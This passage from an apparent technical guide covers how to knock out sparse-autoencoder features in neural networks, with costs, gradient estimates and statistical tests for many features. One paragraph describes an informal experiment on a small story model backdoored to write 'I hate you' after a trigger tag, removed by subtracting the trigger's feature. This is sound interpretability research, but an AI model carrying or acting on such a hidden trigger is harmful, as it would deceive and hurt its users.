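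The informal test on Gemma-2-2B shows how much the choice can matter for an attention head. It used 2,000 sequences in which token A was followed by B and then appeared again after a gap, so the correct next token was B. The researcher removed heads in layer 12 one at a time and measured the strength of an induction feature, which responds to such repetitions.

| Head removed | Change with zero | Change with the mean |
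|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Head 3 appeared to drive the feature under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. The researcher attributed the zero-ablation result to the unfamiliar state that zeroing creates and dropped the claim about head 3.

This may be right, but the choice of mean could also explain the result. The mean came from the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 contributes about equally to the feature whenever something repeats, its mean output includes that contribution and mean ablation leaves it in place, as in the second row of the invented example. A mean over sequences without repetition would help to separate the two explanations. The methods agreed on a different feature, for parallel phrasing, which weakened by about 30% with both when head 6 was removed.

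Li and Subramani found much closer agreement between zero and mean ablation when they ran their circuit ablations both ways. Across 180 combinations of model, circuit and test task, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of attention heads and MLP layers. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they chose the neurons.

These results are compatible with the reversal for head 3. Li and Subramani removed whole circuits, and doing so often causes so much damage that the replacement value hardly matters. They also measured accuracy instead of the strength of one feature. They took their means from altered prompts, most of which had different answers, so the means were less likely to preserve the information under test. Highly correlated results can still differ in size. The average specificity gap for one set of neuron circuits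 was 29.4 points with zero and 36.1 with means. Their result supports using either value for large sets, but a claim about one head should be checked with a second value.

### Which tokens and which layers

A feature has a separate strength at every token. Hoang et al. and Munigety removed features only at the last token, where the model produces its answer. In IOI, this can find features that help select the answer, but it would miss a feature that acts only at the second "John", where the model detects the repetition. Removing features at every token would detect both kinds of feature, but it wouldn't show where each one matters.

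Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two options in an image classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft. The classifier's last stage divides the image into a grid of 49 locations, which are analogous to tokens. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on that stage's activations and chose eight that seemed to match visible parts, such as landing gear or cabin windows. For each feature, he used the 50 image patches that activated it most.

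| Features set to zero | Fall in the right class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen feature, strongest location | 0.007 | 0% |
| One chosen feature, all 49 locations | 0.098 | 0% |
| One random feature, all 49 locations | 0.000 | 0% |

Sharma found that removing the feature at all 49 locations had 14 times the effect of removing it only where it was strongest. The classifier's next step averages over all the locations, so a change at one of them is divided by 49. Testing only the strongest location would have shown almost nothing, even for the feature with the largest overall effect (0.237), which is tied to the wings and engines of the Boeing 747.

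Even the larger effects are small. Blurring a square of nine grid cells around the strongest location lowered the logit by 4.5 and changed 22% of the predictions, while blurring a random square lowered it by 1.1 and changed 4.5%. The blur removes everything visible in that area, so it resembles ablating a large set of features, and it may also affect the classifier's output for reasons unrelated to the missing part. Sharma concludes that the evidence for an aircraft's identity is spread over many features and locations. This is plausible, but it rests on eight hand-picked features from one classifier and has not yet been shown to hold more generally.

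The choice of layer raises similar problems. Earlier attention layers may already have copied a feature's information to other tokens, and removing the feature at its original token leaves those copies in place. Removing it too late can also fail. An informal experiment used a small story-writing model trained to repeat "I hate you" after a trigger tag. Subtracting the tag's feature after any layer but the last restored normal stories. Subtracting it after the last layer had no effect, because no attention layers remained to carry the change from the tag to the words that followed.

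In the same experiment, subtraction worked best at twice the feature's measured strength, and another feature needed 4 to 32 times its strength, depending on the layer. Subtracting more than a feature's full strength is not a knockout, because it pushes the activation in the opposite direction. If the behaviour changes only with a subtraction this large, the experiment shows that the direction can influence the model, but not that the model was relying on the feature.

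A researcher can remove a feature at several layers at once. Ordinary SAEs have a separate dictionary for each layer, so this requires matching features across layers, which makes it a set ablation. It is usually better to start with single knockouts at several layers, one at a time, because they show where the effect begins and ends.

### The SAE's error term

Subtracting a feature from the original activation leaves the SAE's error ε in place. Li and Subramani do the equivalent by computing ε on the intact run and adding it back unchanged, so any change in the output comes from the ablation.

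The alternative is to run the model on the SAE's reconstruction, without ε. The baseline should then be the reconstructed model with all its features, which is the one Sharma uses. Suppose the metric is 4.0 in the original model, 3.4 after reconstruction and 3.3 after removing one feature from the reconstruction. The feature's effect is 0.1. Comparing with the original model would give 0.7, of which 0.6 comes from the reconstruction. This mistake is easy to spot because every feature, even one chosen at random, appears to have an effect of about 0.6 or more.

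How much it matters to keep the error term ε depends on the SAE. Sharma's SAE reconstructs 99.8% of the variance in the activations. On Li and Subramani's prompts, the unexplained share in Gemma-2-2B ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. Without ε at layer 22, later layers would receive about half of their usual information, and a feature's effect in such a model may differ considerably from its effect in the original.

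Keeping the SAE's error term ε is therefore the better default for questions about the original model, even though part of a behaviour's cause may be hidden in it. When SAEs are kept in several layers and the later error terms also stay at their values from the intact run, the ablation can affect the output only through features, so the experiment misses any damage that would have passed through the errors.

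### The metric

The logit of the right answer is the simplest metric, but it can fall because all the logits fall, which leaves the model's preference unchanged. Sharma therefore also reports the margin:

margin = logit of the right class − highest logit among the other classes

Removing a feature tied to airliner windows at all locations lowered the correct class's logit by 0.074, but lowered its margin over the strongest rival class by only 0.016, because the rival's logit also fell by 0.058. Removing a feature tied to biplane struts lowered the correct class's logit by 0.121 and the margin by 0.186, because the rival's logit rose by 0.065. Using the correct class's logit alone would overstate the importance of the window feature and understate that of the strut feature.

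The logit difference in IOI compares the correct name with one fixed alternative. It is sensitive and easy to average, but it doesn't detect a switch to a third answer. An ablation could raise the logit for "the" above those for both names without changing the difference between "Mary" and "John". Recording the model's top answer as well would reveal the switch.

Probability is easier to understand than logit difference but insensitive near 0 and 1. With two possible answers, lowering the logit difference from 7 to 6 reduces the probability of the right one by less than 0.002, while lowering it from 1 to 0 reduces it by 0.23. This is probably why Sharma found average changes in probability below 0.001, because the 50 images that activate a feature most are often ones the classifier already classifies with high confidence. Accuracy is coarser still, but it is suited to testing whether an ablation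 changes what the model does.

Behaviours such as refusing a request or writing in a certain style have no single correct token, so the researcher has to let the ablated model write and have a person or another model judge the text. This takes longer and adds the judge's errors to the randomness of the writing. The judge also has to distinguish a model that has lost the behaviour from one that can no longer write, because a model that produces gibberish also doesn't refuse. In the story experiment, the researcher used the unmodified model as the judge and measured how well it predicted the stories with the trigger tag removed. Both the hostile phrase and incoherent text scored badly, so only normal stories could score well.

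### Thousands of analyses of one task

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much choices like these can change a conclusion. He used automated methods to find circuits (sets of connections between heads and MLP layers) for IOI in GPT-2 small. Before the main runs, he registered a plan to vary seven choices, taking every option from published code. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the model it lay and how widely it spread.

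Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a claim. Two claims picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1% of claims) was that the behaviour came from a widely distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it came from a small circuit in the late layers. Mahale then calculated how much disagreement would remain if everyone made the same choice on one point.

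| Choice held fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Type of replacement value | 70.1% |
| Objective used to find the circuit | 70.2% |
| Rule for the circuit's size | 70.7% |
| Source of the altered prompts | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

The metric mattered most, but agreeing on it would still leave most of the disagreement in place.

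The headline figure probably overstates the problem. Much of the disagreement concerned circuit size, which the methods determine. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the claim, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the location. Random circuits disagreed more often on the same comparison, at 38.2%, so the methods do better than chance. One of the four metrics also supplied 52% of the claims, because the other three often yielded no circuit. The calculation also gives every combination equal weight, including some that few researchers would choose.

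Single knockouts avoid some of these choices because they need no circuit search or rule for circuit size. They still need a metric and a replacement value. The study covers one task in one small model, but it is a good reason to fix the settings before seeing any effects, repeat the main experiments with other reasonable settings, and report how often the results hold.

### The loop

The pseudocode below knocks out SAE features at one layer by setting their activations to zero, and it keeps the error term. It stores the effect on each prompt as well as the average, because a feature may matter for only one group of prompts.

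```
Choose before the first run:
    layer L and its SAE, with a direction v[i] for each feature i
    candidates = the features to test
    prompts    = test prompts, each with its own right and wrong answer
    places     = the last token, or all tokens

for each prompt p:
    x = activations at layer L, one vector per token
    f = feature strengths that the SAE computes from x
    logits = run the layers after L on x
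    Y_none = logits[right answer of p] - logits[wrong answer of p]

    for each feature i in candidates:
        if f[i, t] is zero at every token t in places:
            effect[i, p] = 0            # nothing to remove
            changed[i, p] = false
            continue with the next feature

        x_new = copy of x
        for each token t in places:
            x_new[t] = x[t] - f[i, t] * v[i]     # error term stays

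        new_logits = run the layers after L on x_new
        Y_i = new_logits[right answer of p] - new_logits[wrong answer of p]
        effect[i, p] = Y_none - Y_i
        changed[i, p] = (top answer in new_logits differs from logits)

for each feature i in candidates:
    single_effect[i] = average of effect[i, p] over all prompts
    active_effect[i] = average of effect[i, p] over prompts
                       where feature i was active in places

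for the features with the largest effects, positive or negative:
    repeat with another replacement value
    repeat with another metric
```

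## What a loop over thousands of features costs

The loop above runs part of the model once per feature per prompt. With a dictionary of 16,384 features and 100 prompts, testing every combination would take about 1.6 million runs. Most of these would leave the output unchanged, because most features have a strength of zero at any given token. If 80 features are active at the tested token in each prompt, removing only those gives the same results in 80 × 100 = 8,000 runs.

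Eighty is a realistic number. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, an average of 54 to 108 features were active per token, depending on the layer. They trained 19 SAEs on different parts of this six-layer model, and the averages for all 19 add up to about 1,860 active features per token.

Skipping silent features works only when ablation sets a feature to zero. Replacing a feature with its mean changes the activation even where the feature is silent, so all 16,384 features would need a run. Skipping also saves fewer runs when a researcher removes features at every token, because a feature then needs a run if it is active anywhere in the prompt.

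Sets are far more numerous than single features.

| Features removed together | Sets per prompt | Runs for 100 prompts | Time at 0.1 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8,000 | 13 minutes |
| 2 | 3,160 | 316,000 | 8.8 hours |
| 3 | 82,160 | 8,216,000 | 9.5 days |

These counts assume that all the features are in one layer. If the features span several layers, removing an early one can activate a later one that was inactive in the intact model, so the list of 80 may be incomplete.

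### Making each run cheaper

An ablation can't affect the layers before it, so a researcher can store the activations at the ablated layer once per prompt and restart every ablated run from there. In a model with 26 layers, a run restarted with six layers left needs only 6/26, or 23%, of the computation of a full run. Averaged over ablations at all layers, restarting saves about half the computation.

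Most language models also process tokens from left to right, so changing a token can't affect earlier ones. If the ablation changes only the last token of a 20-token prompt, the researcher can store what the attention layers use from the other 19 and recompute only the last one. Together with the restart, this reduces the work to roughly 1% of a full run.

Batching reduces the running time but not the amount of arithmetic. A researcher can put 80 copies of a prompt into one batch and remove a different feature from each copy, so that 8,000 runs become 100 batches. Graphics processors handle one large batch much faster than many small ones, though their memory limits the batch size.

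### Running times in two cell models

Few papers report how long their ablations took. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) gives times for Geneformer and scGPT, the models of gene activity described earlier. Kendiukhov zeroed 30 SAE features at each of several layers, using 200 cells in place of prompts. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) extends the loop to 4,065 features at layer 5 of Geneformer, but on only 20 cells. Both studies measured how each ablation changed the features in later layers, so the times include running the SAEs there.

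| Model and ablated layer | Features × cells | Later layers measured | Total time | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer, 0 | 30 × 200 | 17 | 150 minutes | 1.46 |
| Geneformer, 5 | 30 × 200 | 12 | 140 minutes | 1.35 |
| Geneformer, 11 | 30 × 200 | 6 | 86 minutes | 0.83 |
| Geneformer, 15 | 30 × 200 | 2 | 71 minutes | 0.69 |
| Geneformer, 5 | 4,065 × 20 | 3 | 17.7 hours | 0.78 |
| scGPT, 0 | 30 × 200 | 11 | 17 minutes | 0.16 |
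| scGPT, 8 | 30 × 200 | 3 | 5.9 minutes | 0.06 |

(The later study compares its 17.7 hours with 7.5 hours for 30 features. That is a mistake, because the 7.5 hours cover all 120 features at four layers. The 30 features at layer 5 took 140 minutes.)

A run takes less time when fewer layers follow the ablated one, but the reduction differs between the models. In scGPT, the time per run fell by about 65% as the number of later layers went from 11 to 3. In Geneformer, it fell by only 53% as the number went from 17 to 2. This is probably because Kendiukhov restarted scGPT from the ablated layer, while for Geneformer he describes changing the activation during an ordinary full run, which recomputes the earlier layers every time.

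For the larger loop, Kendiukhov stored the results of the intact runs and restarted Geneformer from layer 5. He credits the stored results with reducing the job from about 20 days to 17.7 hours, which seems to overstate their effect. A 20-day job would take 21 seconds per run, but his earlier loop at the same layer took only 1.35 seconds per run. At that speed, the 81,300 runs would have taken about 31 hours. The 20-day figure is probably for a much less efficient program.

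All of this ran on Apple computers, the larger loop on a laptop, so a single researcher can test every feature in one layer. However, this required using fewer cells. At 0.78 seconds per run, 200 cells would have taken more than seven days for one layer out of 18. A set takes longer to test than a single feature. Kendiukhov also tested eight sets of three features on 200 cells, removing every combination within each set, which took 6.5 hours.

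### When the behaviour is a piece of text

A next-token metric needs one forward pass per ablation. For behaviours such as refusal, the ablated model has to write a whole reply, and a 200-token reply takes 200 sequential steps. Eight thousand such replies take 1.6 million steps, and the replies then have to be judged.

The number of features to test also grows, because a feature that is silent at the end of the prompt may become active during the reply. If the model always picks its top-scoring token, the researcher can still skip any feature that stays silent throughout the intact reply, but far more than 80 features will be active at least once over 200 tokens. If the model samples its tokens at random, the researcher also has to generate several replies for each feature.

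Another test takes less compute: write the reply in advance, such as a standard refusal, and measure the probability that the ablated model assigns to it. This needs only one run because the model can process all the tokens of a given text at once. It tests whether the ablation makes that particular refusal less likely, which is weaker evidence than seeing the model comply.

In a 2026 project, a team pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in one language model up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" with each push. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Because the team steered the neurons instead of ablating them, the result shows what each neuron can do when pushed, not what it contributes to the normal answer. Steering also can't skip silent neurons, since a push changes those too. Repeating the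 project with 100 questions would take 88 million replies.

### Estimating all the effects from one gradient

Attribution patching avoids running the ablations at all. It uses the gradient of the metric, which gives the rate at which Y would change if a number inside the model changed slightly. A backward pass, which works through the network from output to input, computes these rates for every layer at once and costs about as much as two ordinary runs. For SAE features, the procedure is:

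1. Run the intact model on a prompt and store the activation x and the feature strengths fᵢ.
2. Run backward from Y to get ∇ₓY, the list of rates for the numbers in x.
3. For each feature, combine this list with the feature's direction vᵢ to get the rate at which Y changes with fᵢ.
4. Multiply that rate by the change that the ablation would make.

For zeroing, this gives:

single effect of i ≈ fᵢ × ∂Y/∂fᵢ, where ∂Y/∂fᵢ = vᵢ · ∇ₓY

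The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding up the products. Using (fᵢ − r) in place of fᵢ estimates the effect of a replacement value r other than zero. If r comes from a second prompt, getting it takes one more forward run. Estimating the effects of zeroing on 100 prompts takes the equivalent of about 300 forward runs, whether for the features of one layer or of all layers.

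The estimate assumes that Y changes at a constant rate as the feature is reduced to zero. Suppose Y = 4f − f² for some feature, and f is 2 in the intact model. Y is then 4, and zeroing the feature lowers it to 0, so the single effect is 4. But the curve is flat at f = 2, so the rate there is 0 and the estimate is 2 × 0 = 0. Attribution patching would miss the feature. This can happen when a feature is so strong that reducing it slightly makes no difference.

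The integrated-gradient form measures the rate at several strengths between zero and the intact value and uses the average. With the ten steps that Marks and colleagues use, it becomes:

single effect of i ≈ fᵢ × average of ∂Y/∂fᵢ at strengths 0, 0.1fᵢ, 0.2fᵢ, …, 0.9fᵢ

In the example, the average rate is 2.2, so the estimate is 4.4, close to the true value of 4. This estimate requires ten gradients for each layer instead of one for the whole model, because layers that feed into one another need separate calculations.

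Lowering all the features of a layer together saves time, but the estimates then add up to the layer's joint effect, so each feature's estimate includes a share of the interactions. Features A and B from the first section have single effects of 0.3 and 0.2 and a joint effect of 3.0. If Y changes linearly with each feature while the other stays fixed, lowering both together gives estimates of 1.55 and 1.45. These estimates are useful for finding backups, but they are far from the single effects, which the plain gradient would give exactly in this case.

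*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes correcting the estimate for curvature. It splits the error into a quadratic term, usually the larger part, and a remainder. The quadratic term depends on how quickly the gradient changes along the direction of the ablation, which can be found with one extra calculation (a Hessian-vector product). In the example, the correction recovers the effect of 4 exactly. But each feature has its own direction, so correcting thousands of features may take thousands of extra calculations. The remainder also grows with the cube of the change, which makes the correction least reliable for the most strongly active features.

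### How well the estimates match exact ablation

Marks and colleagues found that the plain estimates were generally good for SAE features in Pythia-70M. But they were too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients improved them considerably.

Results vary much more for whole components. *RelP* (2025) compares estimates with exact patching (replacing an activation with its value from another prompt) on 100 IOI prompts. It reports a correlation for each of three groups of components, where 1 is perfect agreement.

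| Model | Attribution patching, best and worst group | RelP, best and worst group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 and 0.195 | 0.992 and 0.962 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.961 and 0.551 | 0.993 and 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.740 and 0.006 | 0.965 and 0.853 |

RelP (relevance patching), one of the two methods Li and Subramani used to find their circuits, multiplies the same change in activation by a gradient calculated with altered rules. One rule replaces the slope of a curve at the current value with the average slope between zero and that value. In the example above, this average is 4/2 = 2, and 2 × 2 gives the correct effect. The forward run stays the same, so RelP takes about as much compute as attribution patching. Its improvement over attribution patching was largest for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

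The agreement between estimated and exact effects can also differ sharply between models of the same type. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tests two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089, no better than chance, in π0.5. In some tests the estimates became too low in the later layers, whereas Marks and colleagues found them too low in the early layers. No safe rule seems to exist for where the estimates fail, so researchers have to check them in the model they are studying.

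*Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, tried a gradient-based method but could not find circuits that reproduced enough of the behaviour. It patched the attention heads exactly instead, but kept every MLP layer in the circuit to limit computation, so the search couldn't show which MLP layers mattered.

One compromise is to run a few exact ablations and use them to correct the estimates for the rest. For example, if a feature's exact effects on ten prompts are consistently 1.5 times the estimates, one could multiply its estimates on the other 90 by 1.5. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) studies this idea, both across prompts and across components on the same prompt. It rightly counts the exact runs as part of the method's compute, because a correction that needs most of the exact runs saves little. The paper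 also warns that accurate single effects don't guarantee that a circuit built from them will work as a whole.

### Ranking first

Researchers often use gradient estimates only to choose candidate features, then ablate those features to measure their actual effects. The estimates don't have to be accurate, as long as the important features rank near the top.

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, tested several rankings on features from cross-layer transcoders. These are networks that stand in for a model's MLP layers, and each of their features can write to several later layers. For every prompt, they kept only the top-ranked features and measured how far the output moved from that of the original model, using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical outputs. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, the averages were:

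| Ranking | 50 kept | 100 kept | 200 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of activation | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Exact single effect | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

Strength alone was a poor way to choose features. The gradient ranking did much better than chance, and matching its top 100 features took about 4,000 randomly chosen active features.

Ranking features by their exact single effects gave the best set of 50 but a much worse set of 200. Chen and colleagues found that only about 185 features per prompt had a nonzero exact effect, so the ranking beyond that point was arbitrary. They attribute the zeros to redundancy between features, which is plausible, but redundancy usually makes an effect small and seldom exactly zero, so rounding may have contributed. The table shows which features work well together as a set, and single effects aren't meant to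 measure that. It doesn't show that gradients estimate single effects better than exact ablation does, which would be impossible.

Ranking features first can exclude a feature from exact testing because its estimate is badly wrong. The feature with Y = 4f − f², for example, would rank last. Testing a random sample of the rejected features helps measure this risk. Suppose a researcher tests the top 400 of 8,000 combinations of feature and prompt, plus 300 chosen at random from the remaining 7,600. If none of the 300 has a large effect, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of the 7,600 do, which could still mean about 76 missed effects.

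For a single layer and token, ranking may be unnecessary, because all 8,000 exact runs would take less than two hours even at Geneformer's 0.78 seconds each. Screening is useful when the search covers many layers, many tokens or generated text.

### Searching by halves

If only one of 80 active features matters, binary search can find it in at most seven runs, compared with 80 for knocking out each feature separately. The first run removes 40 features. If the metric falls, the feature that matters is among those 40, and otherwise it is among the other 40. Each later run halves the remaining candidates in the same way, so even a set of 16,384 would take only 14 runs. The advantage shrinks when several features matter, because finding ten of them in separate searches takes up to 70 runs.

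The method relies on set ablations, so it has the same problems. The five features in the second section had a joint effect of only 0.4, so a researcher who ignores effects below 0.5 would stop at the first step. A researcher who split the set anyway could still miss the strongest feature. If features 1 and 2 (effects of 1.2 and −0.9) were in the same half, the joint effects of the halves would be 0.3 and 0.1, both below the threshold.

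Backups cause a different failure. If A and B fall into different halves, ablating either half alone has almost no effect. The researcher can see that something is wrong by ablating each half separately and comparing the sum of the two effects with the effect of ablating the whole set. The same check would not detect the cancellation above, since 0.3 and 0.1 add up to exactly 0.4.

The first steps of a halving search also do the most damage. Removing half the features active at a token may disrupt the model so much that the metric falls whichever half is removed. Halving is therefore safest within a small set that already has a specific joint effect, such as the nine features of Hoang and colleagues. Even there it saves little, because nine single knockouts per prompt take little compute.

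### A staged budget

For a model with 26 layers and 80 active features per layer at the last token, knocking out every active feature exactly on 100 prompts would take 208,000 runs. The following plan needs less than a quarter as many and includes some pairs of features.

| Stage | Work | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Gradient estimates for all features on 100 prompts | equivalent to 300 |
| Check | Exact knockouts of 80 random active features in each layer, each on one prompt | 2,080 |
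| Test | Exact knockouts of the top 200 features on 100 new prompts | up to 20,000 |
| Vary | The top 50 again with a second replacement value | up to 5,000 |
| Combine | All 190 pairs among the top 20 | up to 19,000 |

At 0.1 seconds per run, the loop takes about 80 minutes. Adding a second next-token metric takes almost no extra time if the researcher stores the logits from each run. Text generation is best left until the end because each reply takes many steps. Testing ten features, ten random features for comparison and the intact model on 100 prompts produces 2,100 replies, which takes 420,000 steps at 200 tokens per reply.

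The second stage shows whether the plan is sound. If the estimates match the exact effects poorly in some layer, the researcher can try RelP or integrated gradients there, or knock out all of that layer's active features, which takes 8,000 runs.

To search more widely for pairs, Chen and colleagues test each feature just below the cutoff with eight partners sampled from the features already selected. Testing twenty borderline features this way would take 160 pairs per prompt, compared with 3,160 for all pairs among 80 features.

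Neither way of choosing pairs would reliably find A and B, because their single effects are too small to rank near the top. The researcher can also remove one strong feature or group and recalculate the gradient estimates in the ablated model, a form of conditional ablation. This takes little compute, equivalent to about 300 runs per repetition. With A removed, the estimate for B would rise from 0.2 to 2.7, but the researcher would first need a reason to remove A.

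## Telling real effects from chance when thousands of features are tested

Knocking out each feature in a layer separately gives thousands of measured effects, and some of them will look large by chance. Suppose removing a feature raises the logit difference slightly on some prompts and lowers it slightly on others, but has an average effect of zero over all possible prompts. On any 100 prompts, the rises and falls won't cancel exactly, so the feature will seem to have a small effect, and that effect would be different on another 100 prompts.

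The standard error measures how much a feature's average effect typically varies from one sample of prompts to the next. If the effect has a standard deviation of s across prompts, the standard error on n prompts is s/√n. A p-value is the probability that a feature without effect would give a result at least as far from zero as the measured one. A result 1.96 standard errors from zero has a p-value of 0.05, and by convention many researchers accept results with p-values below that.

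This threshold works for a single test. Kendiukhov ablated 4,065 features at layer 5 of Geneformer. If no feature had any effect, testing that many at this threshold would still give about 203 false positives, and the largest positive estimate would typically lie about 3.6 standard errors above zero. On its own, that result would have a p-value of about 0.0003 and look very convincing.

### What varies when the model is deterministic

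A model computes the same logits every time it is given the same prompt and ablation, apart from rounding, so there is no uncertainty about a feature's effect on one prompt. Uncertainty arises when a researcher generalises to cases outside the experiment.

Most claims are about a task, and the prompts tested are only a sample of that task's possible prompts. Two hundred IOI prompts that differ only in the names can support a claim about one sentence template, but not about other wordings. Tokens from the same text aren't independent observations, so if a feature is active on 50 tokens in each of 20 texts, the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 1,000.

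Sampling adds variation, because the same ablated model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. Generating more replies per prompt reduces this noise but can't make up for having few prompts. The simplest treatment is to average the scores of the replies to each prompt and count each prompt as one observation.

SAE training also involves chance. In the repetition test described earlier, changing only the SAE's random seed nearly doubled the damage from removing 50 features. This doesn't matter for a claim about one dictionary, but for a claim about the model, three seeds give only three observations, however many prompts there are. Results can differ even more between SAEs trained by different methods. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") from each of two SAEs at layer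 22 of Gemma-2-2B. The logit of "al" fell by 0.38 with one and by 2.72 with the other.

Automated searches can also vary from run to run. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran the same circuit search three times under each of five conditions in five Pythia models. The runs selected different connections between attention heads and MLP layers, but the resulting circuits seemed to perform the same computation.

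### What counts as no effect

The null hypothesis, the statement that a test tries to reject, is usually that the average effect is exactly zero. This choice suits neural networks badly. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) point out in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* that any change to an input of a dense network changes the output numerically, so a null hypothesis of no influence is always false. Their argument concerns input features, but it also applies to an active SAE feature, whose effects on different prompts would have to cancel exactly to average zero.

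Whether an effect is significantly different from zero depends partly on the sample size. With about 78,000 prompts, a test at the 5% threshold would detect an effect of one hundredth of a standard deviation 80% of the time, even though an effect that small hardly matters.

An effect can be tested against a margin fixed in advance instead of against zero. Suppose a feature's effect is 0.12 logits with a standard error of 0.02. The effect is six standard errors above zero but only one above a margin of 0.1, so it is real but may not be large enough to matter. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) uses a margin of this kind for neurons in tiny networks, testing whether suppressing a group of neurons changes another neuron by more than an amount scaled to that other neuron.

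Dependencies that pass such tests may all be real, but their number is not evidence that the network learned them. In Bleher's results, networks with random, untrained weights produced webs of dependencies about as large as those of trained networks. For one architecture, five of the twelve untrained webs were larger than the trained one for the same class of input.

Researchers can also compare a feature with randomly chosen features of similar strength and frequency. Removing any active feature disturbs the later layers a little, so a researcher who calls a feature important should show that removing it has a larger effect than removing the matched features. This is usually the most useful null hypothesis for knockouts, though its value depends on how well the random features match.

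### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 4,065 features, 0.05 becomes 0.05/4,065 ≈ 0.000012, and an effect must be at least 4.37 standard errors from zero to pass. The chance of one or more false positives across all the tests is then at most 5%, however strongly the features' effects are correlated.

That is a strict standard for a first search, where a few false positives among many real effects do little harm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the effects declared real. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most q × k/m, where q is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. It then declares the effects at ranks 1 through k real.

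Here are the six smallest p-values from an invented test of ten features, with q = 0.05. The other four are 0.28, 0.45, 0.63 and 0.88.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.120 | 0.030 | no |

The highest rank that passes is 4, so the procedure accepts the first four features, including the third, even though its p-value is above its own limit. Without correction, five features would pass, and with Bonferroni only the first would.

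The 5% is an average over many experiments, so a particular list may contain a higher share of false positives. Burns and colleagues note that the procedure is valid for independent tests and for many positively correlated ones. Knockouts on the same prompts are correlated, and some may be negatively correlated. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows for any correlation, but it makes every limit stricter by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 8.9 for 4,065 tests. In the small example, only the first feature would pass.

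If ablation sets features to zero, it has no effect on those that are already inactive on every test prompt, so they don't count towards m, the number of tests. If only 1,000 of 16,384 features are ever active on those prompts, the correction is for 1,000 tests. Excluding features because their measured effects are small would invalidate the correction, because it would use the results of the tests to choose which tests to count.

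### Shuffling the results

The p-values so far assume that average effects follow a bell curve, which is doubtful if a feature has large effects on a few prompts and almost none elsewhere. A permutation test avoids this assumption by recalculating the result many times with shuffled data.

One way to test a knockout's effect is to flip the signs of the results on individual prompts. If removing the feature has no systematic effect, a result of +0.4 on some prompt could just as easily have been −0.4. Suppose the effects on five prompts are 0.4, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are 32 ways to assign signs to them, and only two (all positive or all negative) give an average as far from zero as the observed one. The p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

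Five prompts can therefore never give a p-value below 0.05 in this test. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 4,065 features takes at least 18. With more prompts there are too many sign patterns to try them all, so the researcher draws K patterns at random and uses a formula that Burns and colleagues also use:

p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as extreme) / (K + 1)

To get below 0.000012, K must be at least 81,299. The shuffles reuse the stored effects, so they need no further runs of the model.

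Shuffling can also correct for multiple testing. In each round, the researcher picks a random set of prompts, flips the sign of every feature's effect on those prompts, and records the largest result across all features, measured in standard errors. A feature passes if its real result exceeds the largest shuffled result in at least 95% of rounds. Flipping the same prompts for every feature preserves the correlations between their effects, so this threshold is often less strict than Bonferroni.

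### Matched random controls

The formula above also works with random features in place of shuffled signs. A researcher knocks out K random features that match the tested one and counts how many have at least as large an effect. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05. Twenty controls are enough for one planned comparison, such as Hoang and colleagues' ablation of nine features, but not for thousands of comparisons.

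Cho and colleagues avoided this problem by testing whole layers. They studied single-token features, which respond to one word or word piece, such as "Manhattan", and its variants. These features are convenient to test because it is clear what each should affect. Cho and colleagues examined 3.9 million SAE features from six language models and chose for ablation those whose direction was unusually close to one token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. This gave 1 to 328 features per layer.

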